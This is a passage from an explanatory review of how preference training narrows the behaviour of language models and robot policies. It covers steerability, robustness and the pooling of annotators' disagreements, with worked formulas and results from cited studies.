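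It's less clear whether the models had retained the opposing view before they were retrained. Their fast recovery extended to work, family and free-form answers, none of which appeared in the retraining, which suggests they didn't have to learn the view from nothing. But the retraining used hundreds of labelled answers from both sides and raised recognition well above its original 76%, so the models must have learned something new. A better test would be to retrain a model trained toward individualism to recognise attitudes to uncertainty. If it could then argue for collectivism again, it had probably retained that knowledge throughout.

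In both cases, the recovery required changing the model's weights. Developers can do this easily, but users of a finished chatbot can't. If the model can't produce a view on request, they can't get it, even if it remains in the weights.

### How one-sided the training was

These experiments deliberately exaggerate what happens in commercial training. Every example for a given model favoured the same side of the same value, and none asked for the other side. Commercial developers train on many subjects at once and include examples of following varied instructions, which might protect steerability. Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models. They also trained only once in each configuration, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

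However, the training labels didn't have to be unanimous to have an effect. In another version of the RLHF experiment, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. At the strongest setting, the models still picked the majority's side by default 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% reversed, the models did so 70% of the time. The researchers also propose a method that trains toward a chosen mix of views, but they haven't tested whether it preserves steerability.

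Released models show a milder version of the same problem. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their finished versions in three model families. They gave each model a few examples, such as one person's survey answers, and measured how well it predicted the next one. The finished version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. But on tests of general ability, it was better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2.

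Sorensen and colleagues suspect that finished models have strong priors that a few examples can't override. Their comparison covers all the training after the base model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. It also tests whether a model can infer a view from examples, which is harder than following an explicit request.

### Asking for several answers at once

A user can also ask for variety without naming an alternative. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt that asks for five responses, each with its probability. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is, instead of asking for a single joke.

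Their reasoning starts with the people who compare responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators do too, the reward model gives a response $y$ to a particular prompt the reward

$$r(y)=q(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $q(y)$ is the response's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias toward text that the reference policy already makes likely. (Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term.) Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

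$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally good, and the reference policy tells one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Without the bias, training would preserve this split. With a bias of $\alpha=0.1$, the split becomes 69/31 at $\beta=0.1$ and 99/1 at $\beta=0.01$. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a bias in 6,874 pairs of responses that people had rated equally correct, where people tended to rate a response as more helpful if a base language model gave it a higher probability.

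A model asked for one joke therefore gives the most typical one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for several jokes, each with its probability, gives the most typical set of jokes, which should resemble the variety in the model's original training text.

They tested this on poems with Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With an ordinary request, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With the new prompt, it stayed at about 30% after both stages. DPO roughly halved the variety users got by default but hardly changed the variety they could get by asking, which was still about a third below the base model's.

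Asking for probabilities may not be essential. In a human study by Zhang and colleagues, people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4. Jokes from ordinary requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and those from a request with probabilities scored 3.01. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking for answers with probabilities does about as well as asking for all possible answers, and sometimes worse.

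Asking a model for a distribution of answers can reveal far more alternatives than repeating an ordinary question. In one test in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a single travel destination produced only two different places, while one request for a distribution produced about 35. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), the distributions that models stated also tended to match people's actual answers more closely than repeated sampling did, except in models trained specifically to predict human behaviour.

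These results are more encouraging than those of Dierking and colleagues, but they concern different alternatives. Dierking and colleagues trained their models against the opposing view on every question, while nobody had trained these models to avoid unusual poems or destinations. Five pieces of advice for the woman with the job offer might also all tell her to go, just in different words.

### Asking for a different kind of adviser

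Users can also ask the model to take on a persona, such as a blunt friend or a member of a particular group. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied how models choose between comforting, challenging and giving practical help. They compared the top-rated human replies to 1,280 Reddit requests for advice with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge classified 91% to 99.8% of the models' replies as supportive and constructive, compared with 46% of the human ones. Two other AI judges gave lower figures for both, but the gap remained large.

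Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse, and they note that it doesn't show that the models lack other approaches. To check whether other approaches were available, they took 77 situations in which the human reply had challenged the person asking. For each, they sampled up to 64 replies from Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, sometimes giving it guidance derived from the human reply. The table shows how often at least one reply challenged the person constructively.

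| Prompt | Within 6 tries | Within 64 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 8% | 21% |
| With a description of the human reply's approach | 22% | 45% |
| With a reconstructed reason for that approach | 23% | 44% |

Guidance nearly tripled the success rate within six tries, so the approach was more accessible than the default suggested. But in over half of the situations, even 64 guided tries produced no success, partly because some human replies were merely harsh. In those cases the guidance encouraged harshness, while only constructive challenges counted as successes. In the 29 situations where the human challenge had been constructive, guidance raised success within 64 tries from 38% to 59%.

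The model's internal activity contained more information about the right approach than its replies did. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations just before it replied. Averaged over three kinds of approach, the classifier identified the right one 65% of the time, while the model's replies matched it 31% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had worked out what to do, because a classifier given only the words of the request reached 60%.

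Restoring variety also doesn't always improve the replies. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model to imitate the human replies, its range of approaches became as wide as people's, but many of its challenges were cynical. Experienced advice-givers ranked models trained this way above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

Personas can also produce caricatures. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compared simulated populations from eight models with real people, and none of the populations matched. In some, the simulated people clustered together, while the models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated the differences between people. Extra training on personas made the populations less varied. The study included no base models, so it can't show whether preference training caused the problem.

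### Telling a robot which way to go

Users can steer a robot only if it has some way of receiving a request. MIMIC, the system in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026), uses written descriptions of behaviour. An AI model that can interpret images first describes how the human demonstrations differ. A diffusion policy then learns to predict movements from the current situation and a description. Another network learns to produce descriptions from the robot's recent behaviour, so the robot can also act without a description from a user.

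In symbols, if $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $m$ the description, the policy is

$$p(a\mid s)=\int p(a\mid s,m)\,p(m\mid s)\,dm$$

This formula separates the robot's default behaviour from its steerability. The default depends on $p(m\mid s)$, how often the system produces each description by itself. Steerability depends on $p(a\mid s,m)$, how the robot moves once it has a description. For example, a Push-T robot might produce "turn the block clockwise" 99% of the time but reliably follow "turn the block anticlockwise" when a user supplies it. Its default would have collapsed, but users could still steer it. Preference training that changed only $p(m\mid s)$ would have this effect, while training that changed the movement network could damage both.

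A designer steers MIMIC by typing a description at the start of a run. The system then replaces it with its own descriptions at set intervals, so the designer's choice may not last the whole run unless the interval is long. Trivedi and colleagues report that on D3IL, the simulated robot tasks described earlier, MIMIC produced more varied behaviour than earlier imitation methods, matched the human demonstrations more closely and often had higher success rates. In Overcooked, a two-player cooperative cooking game, MIMIC worked better with simulated human partners than agents trained by other imitation methods did.

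Longhini and colleagues trained robots to behave differently for different numerical codes, so a user could in principle choose a route by choosing its code. But a number doesn't describe the route, so someone has to run each code and record the result before a user can choose sensibly. MIMIC's descriptions avoid this problem, as long as the robot follows them.

MIMIC learns only by imitation, so its results don't show whether language steering would still work after preference training. The results of Dierking and colleagues suggest that researchers could check this by giving the robot descriptions of both preferred and rejected behaviours after preference training and counting how often it carries out each one.

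### Knowing what to ask for

A user can't ask for an alternative she doesn't know about. The woman with the job offer knows that she could stay, so she can ask for the case for staying. But she may not have thought of asking the employer for a later start or a trial period. If she hasn't, and the chatbot never mentions these options, its ability to discuss them on request doesn't help her.

People may also not ask for the approach that would help them most. Someone in denial about a problem, for example, is unlikely to ask to be challenged. Kumar and colleagues trained a version of Olmo 3 to challenge people more often when the situation called for it, and had 159 experienced advice-givers compare its replies with those of the original model. The advice-givers ranked the new model higher 49.5% of the time when asked which reply the person would want now, and 56.3% of the time when asked which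 would help more in the longer term. They also rated the new model's replies as slightly more likely to do harm. Nobody followed up with the people who had originally asked for advice.

Developers can do some of the asking for users. Zhang and colleagues put their request for five responses in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so the user can type an ordinary question. She would then see options she hadn't thought to request, but she would have more to read and would still have to judge which advice was good.

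## What a single way of acting costs in robustness

A user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask for another, but a robot that meets an obstacle may have nobody to tell it what else to try. Researchers often give this as a reason to keep several modes. The argument has three steps:

1. Conditions change after training, and a change can block one way of doing a task.
2. A policy with several modes still has another way that works.
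3. The policy will use it.

When conditions change and block a robot's usual way of acting, an alternative may not work either, because the same obstacle blocks it or because the robot has learned it badly. For example, Zhang and colleagues restored a way of rotating a QR code, but it usually failed. Even a reliable alternative doesn't help if the robot keeps trying the blocked route.

### Random choice and repeated tries

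Suppose a delivery robot can pass a shelf on the left or the right, and someone leaves a box on the left. A policy that picks a side at random gets through half the time on one try. Over $k$ independent tries, its chance of getting through at least once is $1-(1/2)^k$. A policy that has collapsed onto the left never gets through. More generally, if a policy takes the open route in a share $p$ of its tries and completes it with probability $q$, its chance is

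$$1-(1-pq)^k$$

The table assumes that the open route always works ($q=1$).

| Share of tries on the open side | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rare and unreliable alternative adds little robustness. The restored QR-code method appeared in 11% of runs and succeeded in 40% of those, so if something blocked all the other methods, the robot would need 66 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

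If the box is equally likely to be on either side, a collapsed robot that always goes left succeeds on a single try 50% of the time, the same as a robot that picks a side at random. But copies of the collapsed robot all fail in the same situations. If a warehouse runs 100 of them, one box on the left could stop them all, whereas about half of 100 robots choosing at random would get past it on the first try.

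Retrying helps only if the robot notices that it has failed and can safely start again, which a car that has hit something can't do. The tries also have to be independent. If the starting position alone determines which way a policy goes, retrying from the same position will lead it to the same box. A robot that could see the box and still choose the right-hand side would need only one try, even if it had rarely gone that way before.

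### Robots with a blocked route

Li, Krohn and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of the whole argument in *Learning Multimodal Behaviors from Scratch with Diffusion Policy Gradient*. They used reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, to train a simulated four-legged robot to navigate mazes. Their method groups successful runs by route and trains a separate estimate of future reward for each group, so that the robot doesn't drop a longer route in favor of a shorter one. Each group also gets a code that a planning program can use to select that route.

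They then put random obstacles in the maze. Whenever the robot stayed in one place for 10 steps, the planner switched it to another route. The robot reached its goal in every run, while robots trained with six other methods succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs. Having other routes was clearly useful. But the paper describes no such planner for the other methods, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the routes from that of the planner. Running the same policy without the planner, so that it picked routes at random, would have separated the two.

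A newer and larger test suggests that selecting the right mode is the harder part. In *From Noise to Control*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of each task done in several ways. They then added barriers or removed handles until only one of the demonstrated ways still worked. They gave every policy one successful demonstration in the changed scene.

Their own method compresses each demonstration into a short code $z$ and arranges the codes so that similar paths have similar codes. A diffusion policy learns to produce movements for a given situation and code. When the scene changes, the policy's weights stay fixed and a program looks for the code that best explains the new demonstration:

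$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(O,\tilde A^k,k,z)\big\|^2+\lambda\|z\|^2$$

Here $\tilde A^k$ is a demonstrated movement with noise $\varepsilon$ added, $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the policy's estimate of that noise, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps the code close to codes seen in training. For a standard diffusion policy, the program searched over the starting noise instead. A regression policy's weights were retrained on the new demonstration.

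The table shows success rates before the change and, averaged over two changed scenes, after it.

| Task | Standard diffusion, before → after | Diffusion with codes, before → after | Retrained regression, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 88% → 94% | 100% → 100% | 23% → 41% |
| Placing a block | 60% → 0% | 98% → 95% | 1% → 8% |
| Taking meat off a grill | 53% → 0% | 73% → 85% | 55% → 73% |
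| Picking up a cup | 16% → 4% | 90% → 90% | 42% → 3% |

The standard policy failed completely at placing the block and taking the meat off the grill, although its training data included a way that still worked. Success rates alone can't show why. The policy may have been unable to select that way, or may have lost it during imitation training, as many diffusion policies do. Its poor result on the cup is less informative because the policy rarely succeeded even with all four handles in place.

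The regression policy's result on the grill task challenges the robustness argument. This policy, built to do one thing in each situation, adapted after retraining on a single demonstration, while a policy trained to represent several ways of acting did not. Where developers can retrain quickly, keeping old modes matters less. But retraining was unreliable and failed almost entirely on two of the four tasks.

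The policy with codes didn't find the open route by itself either, but relied on the demonstration. In a harder version of the drawer task, where none of the original ways worked, using the code for that demonstration without further search gave 98% success. On a real robot opening a drawer, the policy with codes succeeded in all five trials in each of three changed scenes, while the standard policy succeeded in three, one and two of the five trials, respectively.

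Longhini and colleagues also tested robots under disturbances, but we can learn little about blocked routes from their tests. They compared fine-tuning with and without their bonus for varied behaviour in their four-goal locomotion task, once with noise added to the robot's sensor readings and once with a joint in one leg locked.

| Disturbance | Success without the bonus | Goals covered | Success with the bonus | Goals covered |
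|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 100% | 1 of 4 | 96% | 4 of 4 |
| Locked joint | 98% | 1 of 4 | 69% | 2 of 4 |

The collapsed robot had a higher overall success rate in both cases. It had practised with the disturbance, so it could settle on a goal it could still reach. The varied robot kept trying all four goals, and with the locked joint it reached them in 2%, 92%, 79% and 98% of attempts.

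These four figures also show how a collapsed policy could fail. A robot that had settled on the first goal before the joint locked might have been nearly helpless afterwards. Testing this would require training both robots without the fault and then locking the joint. None of these experiments used preference training, so they don't show how much robustness a robot loses when such training removes a route.

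### Repeated answers from language models

For a language model, trying again means drawing another answer. If a program can check the answers, one correct answer among many is enough. Without a checker, one can draw several answers and keep the most common final result, a method called majority voting.

Voting favours the most common answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time. If its errors are scattered over many numbers, the correct number is the most common answer, and a vote over enough answers will nearly always pick it. If the other 60% of its answers are all the same wrong number, the vote will nearly always pick that number instead.

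Karouzos and colleagues measured the benefit of voting among 16 answers for the Olmo 3 models. On school mathematics, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the finished Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Lost variety can't explain this whole difference, because Think already solved 93% of the problems on its first attempt and could gain at most 7 points, while the base model could gain 44. The problems Think got wrong were probably also harder. Even with voting among 16 answers, the base model was less accurate than Think was with one answer.

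Comparing two models with similar accuracy is more informative. On algebra, Think with its written reasoning switched off solved about 49% of problems on the first attempt, as did a model trained from the base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. The second model's correct answers were about twice as varied. Voting raised Think's accuracy by 7 points and the second model's by 15. At least one of the 16 answers was correct on 68% of problems for Think and 79% for the second model.

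This supports the idea that variety makes repeated attempts more useful, although the two models also differed in other ways, including Think's training to reason before answering. Variety among correct solutions can't directly affect a vote, because they all give the same final answer. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. A model that uses several methods may be less likely to repeat one mistake, but Karouzos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

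Preference training alone had a smaller and less consistent effect. The table compares the Instruct model before and after its DPO stage.

| Task | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 73% → 77% | 95% → 96% |
| Algebra | 56% → 51% | 83% → 82% |
| Geometry | 27% → 23% | 61% → 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 63% → 73% | 96% → 97% |
| MBPP (programming) | 32% → 33% | 55% → 54% |

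Someone with a reliable checker and time for 16 attempts would have lost little from preference training, except in geometry. The model also got worse at geometry on a single attempt, so a loss of variety may not explain the decline.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues say this is because the models converge on the misconception, and collapse then amplifies it. But voting also lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model, the least collapsed model in the main comparison. Voting fails whenever a model's most common answer is wrong, even if the model also gives many other answers.

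The base model's varied answers could still have been useful with a better way of choosing among them. At least one of its 16 answers was correct on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct, but voting discarded most of the base model's correct answers.

### The case for one mode

People near a robot may be safer if it always moves the same way. Someone who works beside an arm that always reaches round the left of a table knows where to stand. If the arm goes right in one run out of ten, she won't expect it, but it will happen often enough to put her at risk of being hit. An even split might be safer, because she would learn to expect both directions.

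A single mode is also easier to test. If a robot completes 299 runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Showing this for each of 24 routes would take 7,176 runs, even if the testers could choose the route. If they couldn't, and one route appeared in only 10% of runs, they would need about 2,990 runs to see that route 299 times. They could test the robot's overall failure rate with fewer runs, but they might miss a rare route that always fails. That failure would matter most when an obstacle blocked the usual route.

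Variety can also make a robot less efficient when nothing is in its way. In one maze without added obstacles, the robot that Li and colleagues trained and a robot trained with a standard method both nearly always reached the goal. The first took 143 steps on average because it sometimes used longer routes, while the second took 83.

Another danger is that a robot with several options will keep switching between them. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a direction of travel. A simple rule picked the direction closest to the goal at every step. It switched directions 55 times and took 143 steps. A learned policy with the same options switched 10 times and took 98 steps, over a path of nearly the same length. In one case, the simple rule turned the robot back and forth until it ran into an obstacle.

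The learned policy had just as many options, so this is a reason for a robot to keep to its choice during a run, not to remove the alternatives. The robot also needs a rule for when to give up on that choice, such as the planner's limit of 10 steps without movement. Predictability likewise requires only that the robot normally does the same thing. A delivery robot could pass the shelf on the left every day and go right only when its camera detects a box, provided that training has kept the right-hand route and someone has tested it.

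## Disagreement among people: pooled preferences and value pluralism

Engineers can test whether a delivery robot's second route works, but no test can settle whether a woman should take a job far away or stay near her parents. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the advice to go and 40% prefer the advice to stay. Preference training normally pools these preferences, treating many people's judgements as if one person had made them. A real disagreement between two groups then looks the same as one person's slight preference for going, and training can make the chatbot give that advice almost every time.

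### How 60% becomes 98%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60/40 split implies a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference policy gives both pieces of advice equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty has the odds

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{go})}{\pi^*(\text{stay})}=e^{0.405/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot advises going 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1, and it advises going 98% of the time, as with the clockwise push in the earlier example. The table shows how the share of replies that advise going varies with the size of the majority.

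| Annotators who prefer going | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Majorities of this size are common. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite two influential projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37% among trained annotators. Developers usually choose β based on the quality of the replies, so the final split between the two pieces of advice is a side effect that no annotator asked for.

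Real training may stop short of this optimum, but Dierking and colleagues found that even divided labels can produce a nearly one-sided default.

### Preference collapse and a remedy

Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences, and they attribute it to the reference policy. Even at β = 1, RLHF reproduces the annotators' 60/40 split only if the reference policy favors neither option. If the reference policy advises going 90% of the time, the trained policy does so 93% of the time. If it advises going only 10% of the time, the trained policy does so 14% of the time, even though most annotators prefer that advice. Making the reward model perfectly accurate or replacing the KL penalty with a related one would not change this.

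In their analysis, complete collapse occurs when the reference policy gives one answer practically all the probability, so the other answer has practically disappeared before preference training begins. The small values of β in the table are a separate cause.

The remedy, called preference matching, aims for a policy that gives each reply a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which would reproduce the 60/40 split. Xiao and colleagues looked for a bonus $R$, depending only on a reply's probability $\pi_i$, that makes this policy the best one. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing, so the following quantity must be the same for every reply:

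$$r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$$

In the desired policy, $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives an equation whose solution is $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The new objective is therefore

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so this is a bonus for randomness with a weight of 1. If advice to go earns a reward of 0.405 and the alternative earns 0, a policy that always advises going scores 0.405, one that does so half the time scores 0.896, and one that does so 60% of the time scores 0.916, the highest possible.

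The formula works badly for whole replies because its bonus for randomness favours gibberish, which vastly outnumbers sensible answers. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to a small model, OPT-1.3B, the text's perplexity (a measure of unpredictability, where lower is usually better) was about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore gave the bonus only to replies that are reasonably probable under the reference policy, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

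With this change, the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the Llama model's replies more than doubled in length, their perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6, and their entropy, a measure of how varied the text is, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

It is also unclear how much of the mismatch concerned opinions. Xiao and colleagues measured it by sampling two replies to the same prompt and comparing their probabilities. They suspect length explains much of the imbalance, since each additional word makes a particular reply less probable. A long reply in favour of staying can be far less probable than a short one in favour of going, even if the chatbot gives both kinds of advice equally often.

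A policy can also match annotators' preferences between replies without matching the split in their views. Suppose a chatbot has one way of wording the advice to go and ten ways of wording the advice to stay, and annotators prefer going by 60 to 40 whatever the wording. A perfectly matched policy gives "go" a weight of 1.5 and each version of "stay" a weight of 1, so it advises staying 87% of the time. Reproducing the annotators' split would require grouping replies by the view they express.

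### Pooling as a vote

With more than two answers, the winner might not even be the majority's favourite. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model cannot see. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count:

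$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, so an answer's score is its average probability of being preferred to another answer.

Suppose annotators compare three replies to the woman: go and arrange care from a distance, stay, or go and move the parents too. Sixty percent rank them in that order, from best to worst. The other 40% rank staying first, moving the parents second, and arranging care from a distance last. Each cell below gives the share who prefer the reply on the left to the one at the top.

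| Reply | Go | Stay | Move the parents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Stay | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Move the parents | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Staying has the highest average, although 60% of annotators prefer going. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures gives staying a lead of about 0.3. With β = 0.1 and even starting odds, that lead produces odds of 21 to 1 in favour of staying. Without the third reply, the odds would be 58 to 1 in favour of going. Which view nearly disappears therefore depends on which other replies are in the dataset.

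Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely reported that staying was the worst option, its average would fall to 40%, and going would rank first.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. If mentioning the grant leaves each of the 80% who don't need it 1 unit worse off and each of the others 20 units better off, users gain 3.2 units on average, but the answer that mentions it still loses 80% of the comparisons.

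Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. However, the ranking learned from comparisons matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way. The danger of giving more weight to strong preferences is that the people with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

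Their alternative trains a reward model to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tried it on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined figure revealed the conflict between the two standards, even though the model was given no labels showing which one the annotators had used.

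Developers could use such a model to find contested questions and examine them by hand. Siththaranjan and colleagues also used it to favour answers whose reward is high even near the bottom of its range, which made the reward model less likely to prefer harmful replies. For the job offer, the same caution might make things worse, because both clear pieces of advice would have a wide range of rewards and could lose to a vague reply that nobody minds.

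### Three kinds of pluralism

A chatbot can represent people who disagree in several ways, and preference training may damage one without affecting the others. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
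- Steerable pluralism: the model faithfully adopts a particular view when asked.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

In a population split 60/40 between going and staying, a model can satisfy one definition and fail the other two, as three imaginary chatbots show.

| What the chatbot does | Presents the range | Adopts a requested view | Matches the population |
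|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets out both cases, even if the user asks for only one | Yes | No | No |
| Advises going, but argues for staying if the user asks | No | Yes | No |
| Advises going in 60% of conversations and staying in 40%, whatever the user asks | No | No | Yes |

Training that shifts the advice from 60/40 to 98/2 ends distributional pluralism. It may leave steerability intact, but experiments by Dierking and colleagues show that strong one-sided training can damage steerability too.

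Each kind also has limits that Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. By the second test, the view that daughters must give up their careers for their parents would be reasonable in some places, though the definition allows further restrictions, such as for safety. If developers count too many answers as reasonable, a model may present weak views as equal to strong ones. Reporting how much support each view has would help, but models in 2024 were bad at this. A model asked to adopt a group's view may produce a stereotype. Someone must also choose which population a model should match, which is difficult for a chatbot with users all over the world.

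### Several views in one answer

Some of the lost diversity described earlier may have a harmless explanation. If a base model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and a finished model always explains both positions, the finished model's replies will be much more similar to each other even though each contains more views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this is largely what happens.

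The base and chat versions of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model each answered 434 controversial yes-or-no questions five times, and GPT-4 sorted the replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's replies took one side, while most of the chat model's presented both. The overlap in vocabulary between replies to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, but the chat model's replies were also about eleven times as long.

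Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model's replies left out content found in the base model's, using 50 open-ended questions from online forums and other sources. When a base reply contained information that the chat reply lacked, GPT-4 usually rated the base reply as unhelpful. They conclude that alignment mostly removed poor content and combined the useful content that remained into longer answers.

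This is good evidence that a fall in variety between replies can overstate the loss of views. The same effect could explain part of the fall that Karouzos and colleagues measured on contested topics. But a reply can count as "both" even if it gives one side five paragraphs and the other a single sentence. Some of the questions don't call for a balanced answer, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. The comparison also covers all of the chat model's training, not just the preference stage.

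A harder test is whether people who hold a view think an answer represents it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people, representative of the US population, and gave each person three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar opinions. A reply counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

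A model's score is the average share of views it covers. For example, participants held six distinct views on gun control. A reply that represents only supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and people with one mixed position (5%) covers two of the six, so it scores 0.33. Weighting each view by its number of supporters would raise that score to 0.66.

| | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by support |
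|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one view per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Counting a view if any of the eight models covers it | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The figure of 0.17 implies roughly six views per question, so a typical reply represented two or three of them. A reply that satisfied only the largest group would have a higher weighted score than seven of the eight models, so the models often failed to satisfy the largest group as well as smaller ones. Reading replies from all eight models would help, but nearly a third of the views would still be missing.

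These results are consistent with those of Lake and colleagues, because a reply that presents two sides of a question can still leave out four of six views. A person may also feel poorly represented by a reply that mentions her view alongside several others. The scores for small groups are uncertain because about 60 people answered each question, so the score for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people's ratings. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not compare any of them with its version from before preference training.

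In a comparison of seven of the models on 15 political questions with an earlier study of perceived political slant, models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. This could easily be chance, since there were only seven models. Even so, a model can seem neutral by giving a bland answer that represents hardly anyone.

A user can also narrow the range without meaning to. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) used *PLURALEVAL*, a method that measures how many of a crowd's distinct claims a model covers, and found that models covered fewer of them once they knew what the user believed. If the woman mentions that she is inclined to take the job, the chatbot may therefore leave out the case for staying.

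Preference training doesn't have to reduce the number of views in an answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned through RLHF to present several perspectives by itself. The effect of training depends on whether the reward gives credit for covering them.

### Whether collapse wrongs minorities

The argument that collapse is unfair depends on the difference between advice and a collective decision. If a town votes on where to build a bridge, 40% of the voters may have to accept a result they dislike, because there will be only one bridge. The woman's decision doesn't stop anyone else from deciding differently. If a chatbot advises everyone to go because 60% of annotators preferred that advice, it imposes a majority decision on a choice that each person could make separately.

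The scale of use makes this worse. A person who dislikes one adviser's values can normally find another, but a single model may advise millions of people, and rival models often give similar answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that leaving out viewpoints can distort public debate and marginalize communities. Pooling preferences can also sacrifice a large benefit to a few people for a small convenience to many, as in the Pell Grant example, without anyone having compared the two.

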